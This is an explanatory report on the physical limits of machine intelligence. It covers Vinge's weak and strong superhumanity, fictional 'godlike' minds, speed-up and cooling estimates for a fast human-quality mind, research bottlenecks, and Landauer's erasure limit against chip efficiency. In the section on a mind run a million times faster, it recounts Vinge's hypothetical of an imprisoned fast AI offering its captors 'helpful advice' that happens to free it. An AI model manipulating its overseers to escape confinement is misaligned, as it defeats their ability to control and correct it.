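# Do the laws of physics cap what machines can achieve? Weakly superhuman, godlike and physically limited AI

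## What weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and godlike mean

The physical limits of machine intelligence are the bounds that the laws of nature set on any thinking machine, whatever its design or hardware. A computer needs energy, gives off heat, takes up room, and cannot send a signal faster than light. Physicists and computer scientists have put numbers on many of these bounds. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) describe the machines they expect with words like "superhuman", "superintelligent" and "godlike", but seldom attach numbers to them. Whether physics sets a low limit on such machines, or one so high that it hardly matters, depends a good deal on which word a writer means.

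Part of this vocabulary goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create minds of greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought our existing models of human affairs would stop working at that point. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good had already described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could build machines better than itself. Vinge divided superhuman intelligence, which Good had treated as a single category, into two.

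Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a brain. "Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is also better in kind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what this would be like, but he illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would gain no human insight from running fast. He guessed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would be a society of many parts, some of them very competent on their own. He also thought that much speculation about superintelligence is implicitly based on the weak kind, and that the strong kind is the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

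The definition of weak superhumanity is more useful to a physicist because it is a ratio. One can pick a speed-up, such as a thousand or a million, and work out what hardware and how much power it would take. Strong superhumanity is defined by a contrast and has no scale, so no calculation can show how much of it the universe allows. Physics can still bound the energy, matter and time available to such a mind.

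### Godlike minds in fiction

Readers usually associate the phrase "weakly godlike" with the British novelist Charles Stross, and its resemblance to Vinge's terms is probably not a coincidence. In Stross's short story *Antibodies* (2000), a character fears that "weakly superhuman A.I.s" are already growing in government laboratories. Godhood in the story comes in stages, and the narrator later wonders whether a disguise might fool "an embryonic god that had not yet reached full omniscience".

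The minds in Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) are much more advanced, but they are still limited by matter and energy. They take apart the inner planets and turn the rubble into computing material, whose capacity approaches one bit (a single 0 or 1) per atom. Stross writes that lifting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries, even with the Sun's entire energy output. The human characters watch most of this from outside, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes, so readers learn about these minds largely through the matter and energy they have to work with.

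*Survivor*, the last chapter of the same novel (Stross, 2005), describes distant, more ambitious minds the size of galaxies that are trying to "hack the Planck substrate", meaning to tamper with physics at its smallest scale. Success would give them a far greater kind of power, which a later work of fiction names.

*To Code The Mind Of God* (2015) is a very short story set in the Eldraeverse, a fictional universe published online. In a planning debate, an academic scolds a colleague for lacking ambition because the colleague only wants to rewrite the universe to remove its more irritating constraints. The academic argues that the universe is a computation, so everything in it, including every computer, is part of a simulation. The laws of physics stay the same as entropy (roughly, disorder) increases, so whatever carries out those laws must be beyond the reach of entropy as we define it.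 A mind that moved its thinking into that layer would escape the running-down of the universe and become the universe's physics. The academic says this would "convert weakly godlike superintelligence directly into its strongly godlike counterpart".

This argument is flawed, because laws that stay the same as disorder grows are no evidence that a machine is executing them, let alone that anyone could get inside it. The definition is still clear enough. A strongly godlike mind makes the laws of physics, whereas a weakly godlike one is subject to them.

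Other writers do not draw this line. In Orion's Arm, another fictional setting, "godlike" minds called archailects use wormholes, which are shortcuts through space, to get past the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold, and then grow almost without limit. The same adjective fits Stross's planet-eaters, but the physics of the two settings is different. These are literary terms with no agreed definition. In this report, "weakly godlike" means a machine that can do whatever the known laws of physics permit, and "strongly godlike" means a machine that those laws do not bind.

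These definitions partly settle whether there is a ceiling. Physics caps a weakly godlike machine by definition, so the only open question is how high the cap is. A strongly godlike machine is defined as one that physics does not cap, and it is unclear whether one could exist. The border between the two moves as scientific knowledge changes, since "known laws" means the laws known at present.

### Superintelligence, and what it cannot do

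Researchers who expect to build such systems use a more sober term, artificial superintelligence (ASI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. It defines an ASI as a system that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains that people care about. This excludes a program like AlphaGo, which beats everyone at the board game Go but does nothing else.

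The definition compares an ASI with a large, well-coordinated group of experts, for example tens of thousands of them working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI reliably does better than such a group, in a tenth of the time or less. The comparison fixes the technology at 2010 because people with better tools could first build an ASI and then hand it the problem. The only level above ASI in this scheme is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

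DeepMind's definition is based on results, while Vinge's two categories are based on the kind of mind that produces them, so the definitions do not match. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour. A single mind of human quality, running a million times faster than a brain, would live through that much time in about five weeks. On a problem that needs only thought, a weakly superhuman machine might therefore count as superintelligent by DeepMind's standard without being qualitatively better than a human mind. This is uncertain, because a group of specialists brings differences of training and opinion that a single mind may lack, however much time it has.

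Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if you count collectives of AI systems. They also state that an ASI is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list six kinds of limit on it.

- Fundamental physics: nothing carries information faster than light, erasing information costs energy, and there is a maximum to the speed of computation and to the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold.
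- Real time: some experiments, on organisms or economies for example, resist accurate simulation and take as long as they take.
- Physical manipulation: finite space and energy rule out some arrangements of matter that logic allows, and building the others takes time and resources.
- Ignorance: incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement restrict what anyone can predict or control.
- Complexity theory: some problems demand impractical amounts of computation in the worst case, though approximate answers often come far more cheaply.
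- Logic: certain questions have no general method of solution, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

This list comes with a warning that it does not readily show whether an ASI could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. For computation, the reason is that a limit on the number of steps rules out a task only if we know how many steps the task needs, and nobody knows that for curing ageing. Arguing that machines will never do something because physics has limits, or that they will because the limits are very high, leaves out the harder step of working out what the task requires.

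### Computing, knowing and doing

The six limits vary so much because people who speak of a "cap" on machines treat three questions as one: how much a machine can compute, how much it can know, and how much it can do. The entries under fundamental physics mainly limit computing, ignorance limits knowing, and the time and energy needed to rearrange matter limit doing. Complexity and logic fall between computing and knowing, because a machine may fail to reach some answers even when it has all the facts.

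A machine can face a low ceiling on one ability without facing a low ceiling on another. A forecaster with a perfect computer but poor thermometers will still get next month's weather wrong, because no amount of calculation can supply the missing facts about the atmosphere. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that being unable to foresee something does not mean being unable to master it, since people deal with the weather both by predicting it better and by finding ways to handle whatever weather comes.

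That seems right, and it weakens many arguments from unpredictability but does not remove them. Preparing for every kind of weather takes more resources than preparing for the kind that arrives, and some aims, such as choosing a dry day for a wedding a year ahead, depend on the forecast.

A machine can also know how to do something but lack the energy to do it. Stross's planet-eaters presumably know exactly how to take Jupiter apart, but they are short of energy, and thinking harder will not produce any.

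### Bits, joules and orders of magnitude

Most of these limits are expressed in a few units. A bit is the smallest amount of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A computer stores it as a 0 or a 1. Eight bits are enough to store one letter of English text. An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as flipping a bit.

Chip makers and AI companies generally count in FLOPs instead. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and it takes much more work than an elementary operation. In one common format each number has 24 binary digits, so multiplying two of them by the method taught in school takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-digit products, plus the additions. Physicists tend to state their limits in elementary operations, so comparing a chip's FLOPs directly with such a limit makes the chip look hundreds of times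 further from the limit than it is.

The joule measures energy. Lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. The watt measures power, the rate at which energy flows: one watt is one joule per second, so a ten-watt lamp uses ten joules every second. Together these give the sum behind most estimates of computing speed:

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

A machine that gets a trillion operations from each joule and draws 1,000 watts performs a thousand trillion operations per second. To go faster, it needs more power or more operations per joule.

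An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000, or 10³. Physical limits are often so many orders of magnitude above what present machines achieve that an estimate of the limit can be off by a factor of two without changing the conclusion.

AI growth is also measured in orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. They call the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it "effective compute". By these estimates, it grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that pace would increase it by ten orders of magnitude, a factor of 10 billion. Physics limits the number of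 operations hardware can perform, but better software can still get more from the same number of operations, up to any mathematical limits.

Stross's claim about Jupiter can be checked using only energy and power. The planet has a mass of about 1.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms, and pulling it apart against its own gravity takes roughly 2 × 10³⁶ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the job would take its entire output for some 5 billion seconds, or about 170 years, if none of the energy were wasted.

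## A human mind run a million times faster

Vinge's weakly superhuman mind is the easiest of these machines to make calculations about, because it differs from a human mind only in speed. Vinge introduced it by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its captors. Over years of its own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at a million times human speed is equivalent to about 57,000 years of human thought.

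### Neurons and transistors

The usual argument for such speeds compares the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. Transistors, the electrical switches in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Even the fastest neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send only about a hundred brief electrical pulses, or spikes, a second, according to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

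At a billion switchings a second, a transistor switches 10 million times between one spike and the next. One switching does far less than one spike, so Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand switchings, one after another, for each spike:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

On these figures, hardware that existed in 2025 could think human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster than a human.

The thousand allows for serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Steps that can run in parallel need more transistors but no more time. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a spike whose strength changes through 999 interactions along its path, none of which a shortcut can skip. They leave out the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire at all. They say scientists have no agreed figure for that, but they would themselves be surprised if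 it needed well over a thousand switchings in series.

A rough check supports them. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 incoming connections and fires when their sum is large enough. Adding the 10,000 numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes 14 rounds instead of 9,999 additions in a row. If each addition needs 30 switchings in series, the sum needs about 420. Real neurons do more than add, because their branches process signals locally and their chemistry changes with use. But even if computing whether the neuron fires took another 10,000 switchings in series, the speed-up would fall only to about 900.

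The firing rate is a weaker assumption. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, and the timing of a spike can matter to within about a millisecond. A machine that had to update every neuron a thousand times a second would be ten times slower. But a billion switchings a second is low for a transistor. On a modern chip, a logic gate (a small group of transistors) responds in roughly ten trillionths of a second. The chip's clock ticks more slowly because a signal has to pass through a chain of gates between ticks. With 100 billion switchings a second, the same sum gives a speed-up of a million. Vinge's figure is therefore about the most that this comparison allows for present transistors, and it leaves no margin if neurons turn out to be more complicated.

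The calculation also assumes that every neuron has its own circuits, which no present AI system provides. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a brain with its rules wired in permanently could not learn. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and a machine that learns has to store their strengths and keep changing them. Present systems hold such numbers in memory and carry them to a shared set of arithmetic circuits, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a much lower figure for the advanced AI he expects soon, roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The difference between 100 and a million is mostly a matter of engineering. Nobody has a program for a human-quality mind either, and fast transistors do not help anyone work out what it has to compute.

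### A day that lasts 2,700 years

At a speed-up of a million, one second outside lasts eleven and a half days for the mind. Other ordinary waits grow in proportion.

| What happens outside | Outside time | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| A message crosses a network and the reply returns | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |
| Someone speaks a sentence | 5 seconds | 58 days |
| A computer runs a simulation | 1 hour | 114 years |
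| The Earth turns once | 1 day | 2,700 years |
| Cells grow in a laboratory dish | 1 week | 19,000 years |

Scientists now do much of their thinking with computers, and a mind running a million times faster would find computers very slow. A processor that ticks 3 billion times a second would tick only 3,000 times in each second the mind experiences. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, performed about 5,000 additions a second. A physicist sped up a million-fold would therefore have a million times as long to think, but computers would seem about as slow as those of the 1940s unless someone also built faster ones or a great many that could share the work.

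Power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that used as much energy per thought would need 20 megawatts to think a million times faster. Large AI data centres already use more than that. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $48,000 a day, or about $18 for each year the mind experiences. The brain's efficiency is only a benchmark. Real hardware may do better or worse, and the physical limit is set by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

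Getting rid of the heat is harder. Twenty megawatts would boil away a brain's volume of water in about a sixth of a second, so the machine has to be much larger than a brain. But it can't be more than about three metres across, because a signal that crosses a brain in ten milliseconds must cross the machine in ten nanoseconds, and light travels only three metres in that time. A present-day rack of AI chips gives off about 100 kilowatts, and the two hundred racks that would add up to twenty megawatts would fill a hall. A mind this fast therefore needs either cooling that removes far more heat from the same space or far more efficient hardware.

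### Why the world sets the pace

Suppose the hardware exists and the mind wants to cure a disease. Some of the work is thought, which now takes almost no outside time. The rest is waiting for cells to grow, chemicals to react and patients to recover, and none of that goes any faster. Computer engineers use a formula for this situation, Amdahl's law. If *w* is the share of a project spent waiting and *s* is the speed-up of everything else, then:

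overall gain = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

| Share of the project spent waiting | Gain if thought is 100 times faster | Gain if thought is a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.98 | 2 |
| A tenth | 9.2 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 50 | 100 |
| None | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If a project spends a tenth of its time in the laboratory, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that time, then going from thinking a hundred times faster to a million times faster raises the project's overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10 times. In a subject that involves no waiting, the same change would make the work 10,000 times faster.

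Amodei reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. He uses an economics term, the "marginal returns to intelligence", for how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei guesses that five things may run short.

The first is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells and animals can't run faster than the biology allows, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity, since some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly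 further ahead than is possible today. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Thinking faster removes none of these directly. Amodei still expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He argues that a few discoveries, mostly of new tools and methods, drive more than half the progress in the field, and that a lack of ingenuity delayed many of them more than a lack of equipment did. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because many discoveries do not depend on each other and researchers could pursue them at once. He is very sceptical of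 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. By the logic of Amdahl's law, making each copy a million times as fast would change his forecast for biology very little. That seems to me the most useful thing about his estimate for judging weak superhumanity, though the estimate is a guess by someone who sells AI.

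He also says that limits which are hard in the short run may soften as intelligence finds ways around them. A commenter in the GreaterWrong discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided. The question is fair, and a fast mind would experience each cell culture as 19,000 years in which to look for alternatives. It might switch from human cells to bacteria, which can double in 20 minutes. But 20 minutes would still feel like 38 years to the mind, and results from bacteria often fail to carry over to people. The best laboratory subjects would be small and quick, like electronic circuits, where a one-microsecond measurement would seem to last a second. Medicine has few such shortcuts unless simulations become accurate enough to replace patients, and making them that accurate requires data from patients.

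In an email debate about Vinge's ideas, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) considered whether faster processors bring faster progress. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that computers had sped up enormously over the century without much change in the rate of progress, and said that the pace at which society absorbs new ideas had long been a limit. Hal Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers perhaps did too little of the world's thinking to matter yet.

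### Mathematics races ahead of the laboratory

Mathematics, where a computer can both produce an answer and check it, seems to have reached Finney's threshold by 2026. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a public table of the largest known networks in 126 categories, which mathematicians have been trying to improve for years. Between January and early October 2026, contributors replaced 192 of its records, in 80 of the categories. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by one of the company's commercial models.

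A mathematical proof is finished once someone has checked it, but a candidate drug still needs years of trials. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day, and that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had 17 candidate molecules in development. The two numbers count different things, so their ratio means little.

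Biology also has cases where the idea came faster than the test. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google AI system, it returned five possible explanations within two days, with his team's unpublished answer at the top, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). The system had no evidence that its first choice was right, so it had not done the team's years of work in two days. Penadés could recognise the answer only because his laboratory had already tested it.

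A better idea can still save laboratory time. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Someone had to run all of those tests, but a laboratory that starts with a better list wastes fewer of them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments set the pace, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing more past results than any one person could.

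Estimates across many fields show the same split. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. According to a news article on the study, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the estimated gain in scientific output is up to 16 times, but only about two times in computational fields with current technology, and laboratory work slows biology and chemistry. By Amdahl's law, if just a sixteenth of the work stays at its old pace, the overall gain cannot exceed 16 times, even if the rest runs a million times faster.

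R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 21% in research analysis and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck, since it may only show that companies have not yet connected AI to their equipment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives more direct evidence. It describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming, and notes that AI can propose new drug molecules at scale but clinical trials are still needed.

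AI has already moved the bottleneck towards testing in some subjects, most clearly where ideas used to be scarce. It is less certain that the bottleneck will stay there. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that automated ideas will only move the backlog to the laboratory unless institutions invest in testing and change how they allocate it. Google DeepMind and others are building automated laboratories for this reason, though Google DeepMind says that these suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster. DeBardeleben accepts up to a point that capable AI should make testing cheaper too, because choosing and interpreting experiments also takes reasoning, but no model can use a measurement that nobody has made, however well it reasons.

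Even mathematics involves some waiting. Thang Luong, who led a mathematical AI project at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI finds results faster than people can review them. This limits human understanding rather than discovery, so a fast mind that didn't need to explain itself could ignore it.

### Can speed add up to quality?

All of this assumes that the quality of the mind stays at the human level. Vinge thought that speed alone would not raise it, just as a thousand years of fast thinking would not give a dog human insight. He thought the same of uploads, which are human brains copied into software. In the 1998 debate that included Finney and colleagues, he wrote that uploads with a faster clock "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even if immortal they would stay within "the original blueprint".

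The dog example shows that speed is not enough for every mind. Extending that conclusion to human minds requires assuming that some better kind of mind stands above people as people stand above dogs. The philosopher of evolution James Miles gives a reason to doubt this in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024). He draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among eight major transitions in the history of life, alongside such events as the origin of sexual reproduction. On this view, a single break separates human intelligence from that of other animals, and there is no higher kind above ours.

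Miles also claims that nature can never produce anything smarter than people, because culture took over from natural selection once language appeared. I would not put much weight on that here. Even if the claim is true of evolution, engineers can select for intelligence whether or not nature does, so the question remains open for machines.

Human history is a better reply to the dog argument. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and Hanson observed in the same 1998 debate that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, though brains had not become any faster. Time added up to insight because people could talk, and later write, and so build on what others had found, which a dog cannot do at any speed. A human mind with thousands of years and a library might therefore achieve a great deal. But the people who filled the library numbered in the billions and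 could run experiments, and one mind alone might keep returning to the same ideas.

Vinge also allowed, in a parenthesis, that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. A fast human mind in software could try this on itself. A modified copy would be one of the few experimental subjects that run as fast as the mind does, and could live through a subjective year in 32 seconds of outside time. Each copy would need another 20 megawatts, and the mind would have to understand itself well enough to know what to change. But if better kinds of mind are possible, weak superhumanity looks like a plausible route to them.

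In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. He starts from the result in computer science that a universal computer can run every program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A brain with pencil and paper is a computer of this sort. Deutsch holds that the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so a mind either has it or, like a dog's, lacks it. In his view, any mind that has it can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with machines. He thinks that if some things remained beyond us even then, the world would not be explicable, and he considers that idea no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

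If Deutsch is right, no mind could be strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense. Physics would also matter more, because physical laws restrict speed and memory. The maximum number of operations and amount of storage that the universe allows would then set the limit of intelligence.

His argument depends heavily on the words "in principle". A universal computer can run any program someone gives it, but it won't necessarily find that program itself. Finding good ideas is a kind of search, and Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility can look only about four moves further ahead, counting both sides' moves, if it runs a million times faster. Chess programs improved so much because people, and later machines,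 found better ways of choosing which moves to examine, which is an improvement in neither speed nor memory.

Deutsch can answer that a better way of searching is knowledge, and that people can learn it. Sometimes they can, but the know-how of a modern game-playing program lies in millions of numbers that no person can absorb as an idea. A person could do its calculations by hand. At one step a second, a billion steps would take 32 years, or 17 minutes of outside time for the fast mind. The fast mind would then have the right move without necessarily understanding why it was right. Deutsch would say that it could work out the explanation later. Perhaps it could, but the theory of universal computers doesn't guarantee that it would do so even in a million years.

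Minds can also differ in how much they learn from each observation. AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Genewein and colleagues place above any superintelligence, makes the fewest prediction errors on average across all the worlds a computer could simulate, with simpler worlds counting for more. By that standard, one learner can be better than another with the same data. For a mind that spends 19,000 years waiting on each cell culture, learning more from each one could matter far more than speed. If a human researcher needs a hundred week-long cultures in a row to settle a question, and a better learner needs ten, the better learner finishes in ten weeks instead of nearly two years. A human mind with centuries to plan each culture would surely need fewer than a hundred as well, but we can't tell from the dog or the universal explainer how close it could come to ten.

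## The energy cost of a bit: chips, brains and Landauer's limit

A human-quality mind running a million times faster than a brain would need 20 megawatts if its hardware used as much energy per thought as a brain does. More efficient hardware would need less, but there is a lower limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information, and he calculated the minimum heat for each bit erased.

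### Resetting a one-bit memory

The simplest memory to reason about is a box containing a single gas molecule, with a removable wall down the middle. A molecule on the left stands for 0 and a molecule on the right for 1. Resetting the memory means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, whichever side it started on.

Before the reset the molecule could be in either half, and afterwards it can be in only one. Entropy depends on how many states a system might be in. For *W* equally likely states it is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm. The reset lowers the memory's entropy from *k* ln 2 to *k* ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain *Q*/*T* of entropy when they absorb an amount of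 heat *Q*, and therefore:

heat per erased bit ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27°C) this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Removing the wall and slowly pushing the molecule into the left half with a piston gives the same answer. The molecule's pressure is *kT* divided by the volume, so halving the volume takes *kT* ln 2 of work, all of which leaves as heat. Someone who already knew that the molecule was on the right could move it across without doing this work. But that knowledge would itself be a one-bit record, and clearing the record for reuse would later take *kT* ln 2 of work.

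Cooling the computer lowers the limit in proportion to the temperature, though on Earth this saves no energy overall. An erasure at 3 kelvin gives off a hundredth of the heat it would at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, so the total is the same. A machine in deep space, where the surroundings are at about 3 kelvin, would keep the saving.

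In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon tested the limit with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser created two resting places for the bead, which served as 0 and 1. To reset the bit, the team lowered the energy barrier between the two places, applied a force that moved the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's path to calculate the heat released. Quick resets released far more heat than the limit, but as the resets became slower, the average fell and levelled off close to the limit of *kT* ln 2. Some individual resets released less, because the limit applies only to the average.

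Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely in 2014. They measured 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* per erasure, close to the theoretical value of 0.69 *kT*. Similar movements of the bead that erased nothing used almost no energy, which is good evidence that the heat comes from the erasure. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues reset tiny magnets of a kind that could serve as computer memory and also got a result that agreed with the limit within the uncertainty. None of these devices was a fast computer, and the beads took many seconds to reset.

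### How far above the limit chips are

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy that present chips use. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of them. The last column divides each figure by Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin.

| Step | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
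| One FLOP on 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a number can use far more energy than calculating with it. A FLOP also erases more than one bit, so comparing its energy use with Landauer's limit requires counting the erasures. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a rough count in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note from the research organisation Forethought. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and outputs one, so it loses eight bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round to ten. Dividing the limit of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by ten gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimate that chips in early 2025 achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude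 below that ceiling.

Ten erasures per FLOP is low for an ordinary circuit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the school method takes 64 one-digit products and dozens of additions, and the circuit overwrites nearly all of these intermediate results during the next calculation. With 350 erasures per FLOP, the ceiling is 10¹⁸ and the gap is five orders of magnitude. A circuit could get near ten only by undoing its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results, which would make it a partly reversible computer.

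Newer chips hardly change the gap. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rates its 2026 model, Rubin, at up to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers. If the chip draws about 2,000 watts, that is 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. But a 4-bit FLOP loses half as many bits as an 8-bit one, so by the same method the ceiling doubles to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, and the gap is 6.4 orders of magnitude. If the power estimate is off by a factor of two, the gap changes by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

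### Why present chip technology would stop sooner

Ho and colleagues, all from the research group Epoch AI, expect CMOS to run out of room long before Landauer's limit. They add up two costs for each FLOP:

energy = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, which must be high enough to keep random thermal motion from flipping the bit. Ordinary chips lose the stored energy at every switch. Ho and colleagues estimate that the minimum loss per switch is between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit. They assume that a 4-bit FLOP needs 30 to 3,000 switches.

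The wires use even more energy. A wire next to other conductors acts as a capacitor, storing electric charge, and the chip charges it to signal a 1 and discharges it to signal a 0. Making wires thinner barely reduces their capacitance, which stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022 while transistors shrank a great deal. At 0.7 volts, charging a wire 240 nanometres long takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is more than 8,000 times Landauer's limit.

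Lower voltage would help most, because the loss depends on its square. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, against about 0.7 today, but its on and off states barely differ at such a low voltage, so Ho and colleagues allow a range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They found that current leaking through idle transistors, which forecasters once expected to account for most of the loss, should be negligible if the voltage does not go too low.

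They then drew values at random from all these ranges many times. The results centre on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. With mid-range values, wires use about four-fifths of the energy. Adjusted for number length, the ceiling is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2023, and still about 190 times that of Rubin. The gap has hardly narrowed because halving the length of the numbers should ideally cut the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, but real chips save less than that.

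Efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. The ceiling matters little to buyers of computation today, because electricity costs much less than the chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, while the chip sold for $30,000. If chips became very cheap, electricity would determine the price of computation.

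This ceiling applies to one kind of machine. Ho and colleagues leave out light-based connections, analogue circuits, chips that calculate inside their memory, carbon nanotubes and reversible logic, so machines using any of these might exceed it. They would all still have to dissipate at least *kT* ln 2 of energy for each bit they erased.

### How efficient is the brain?

At 310 kelvin, the brain's temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Nobody knows how much the brain computes, so we can't judge how close it comes to this limit.

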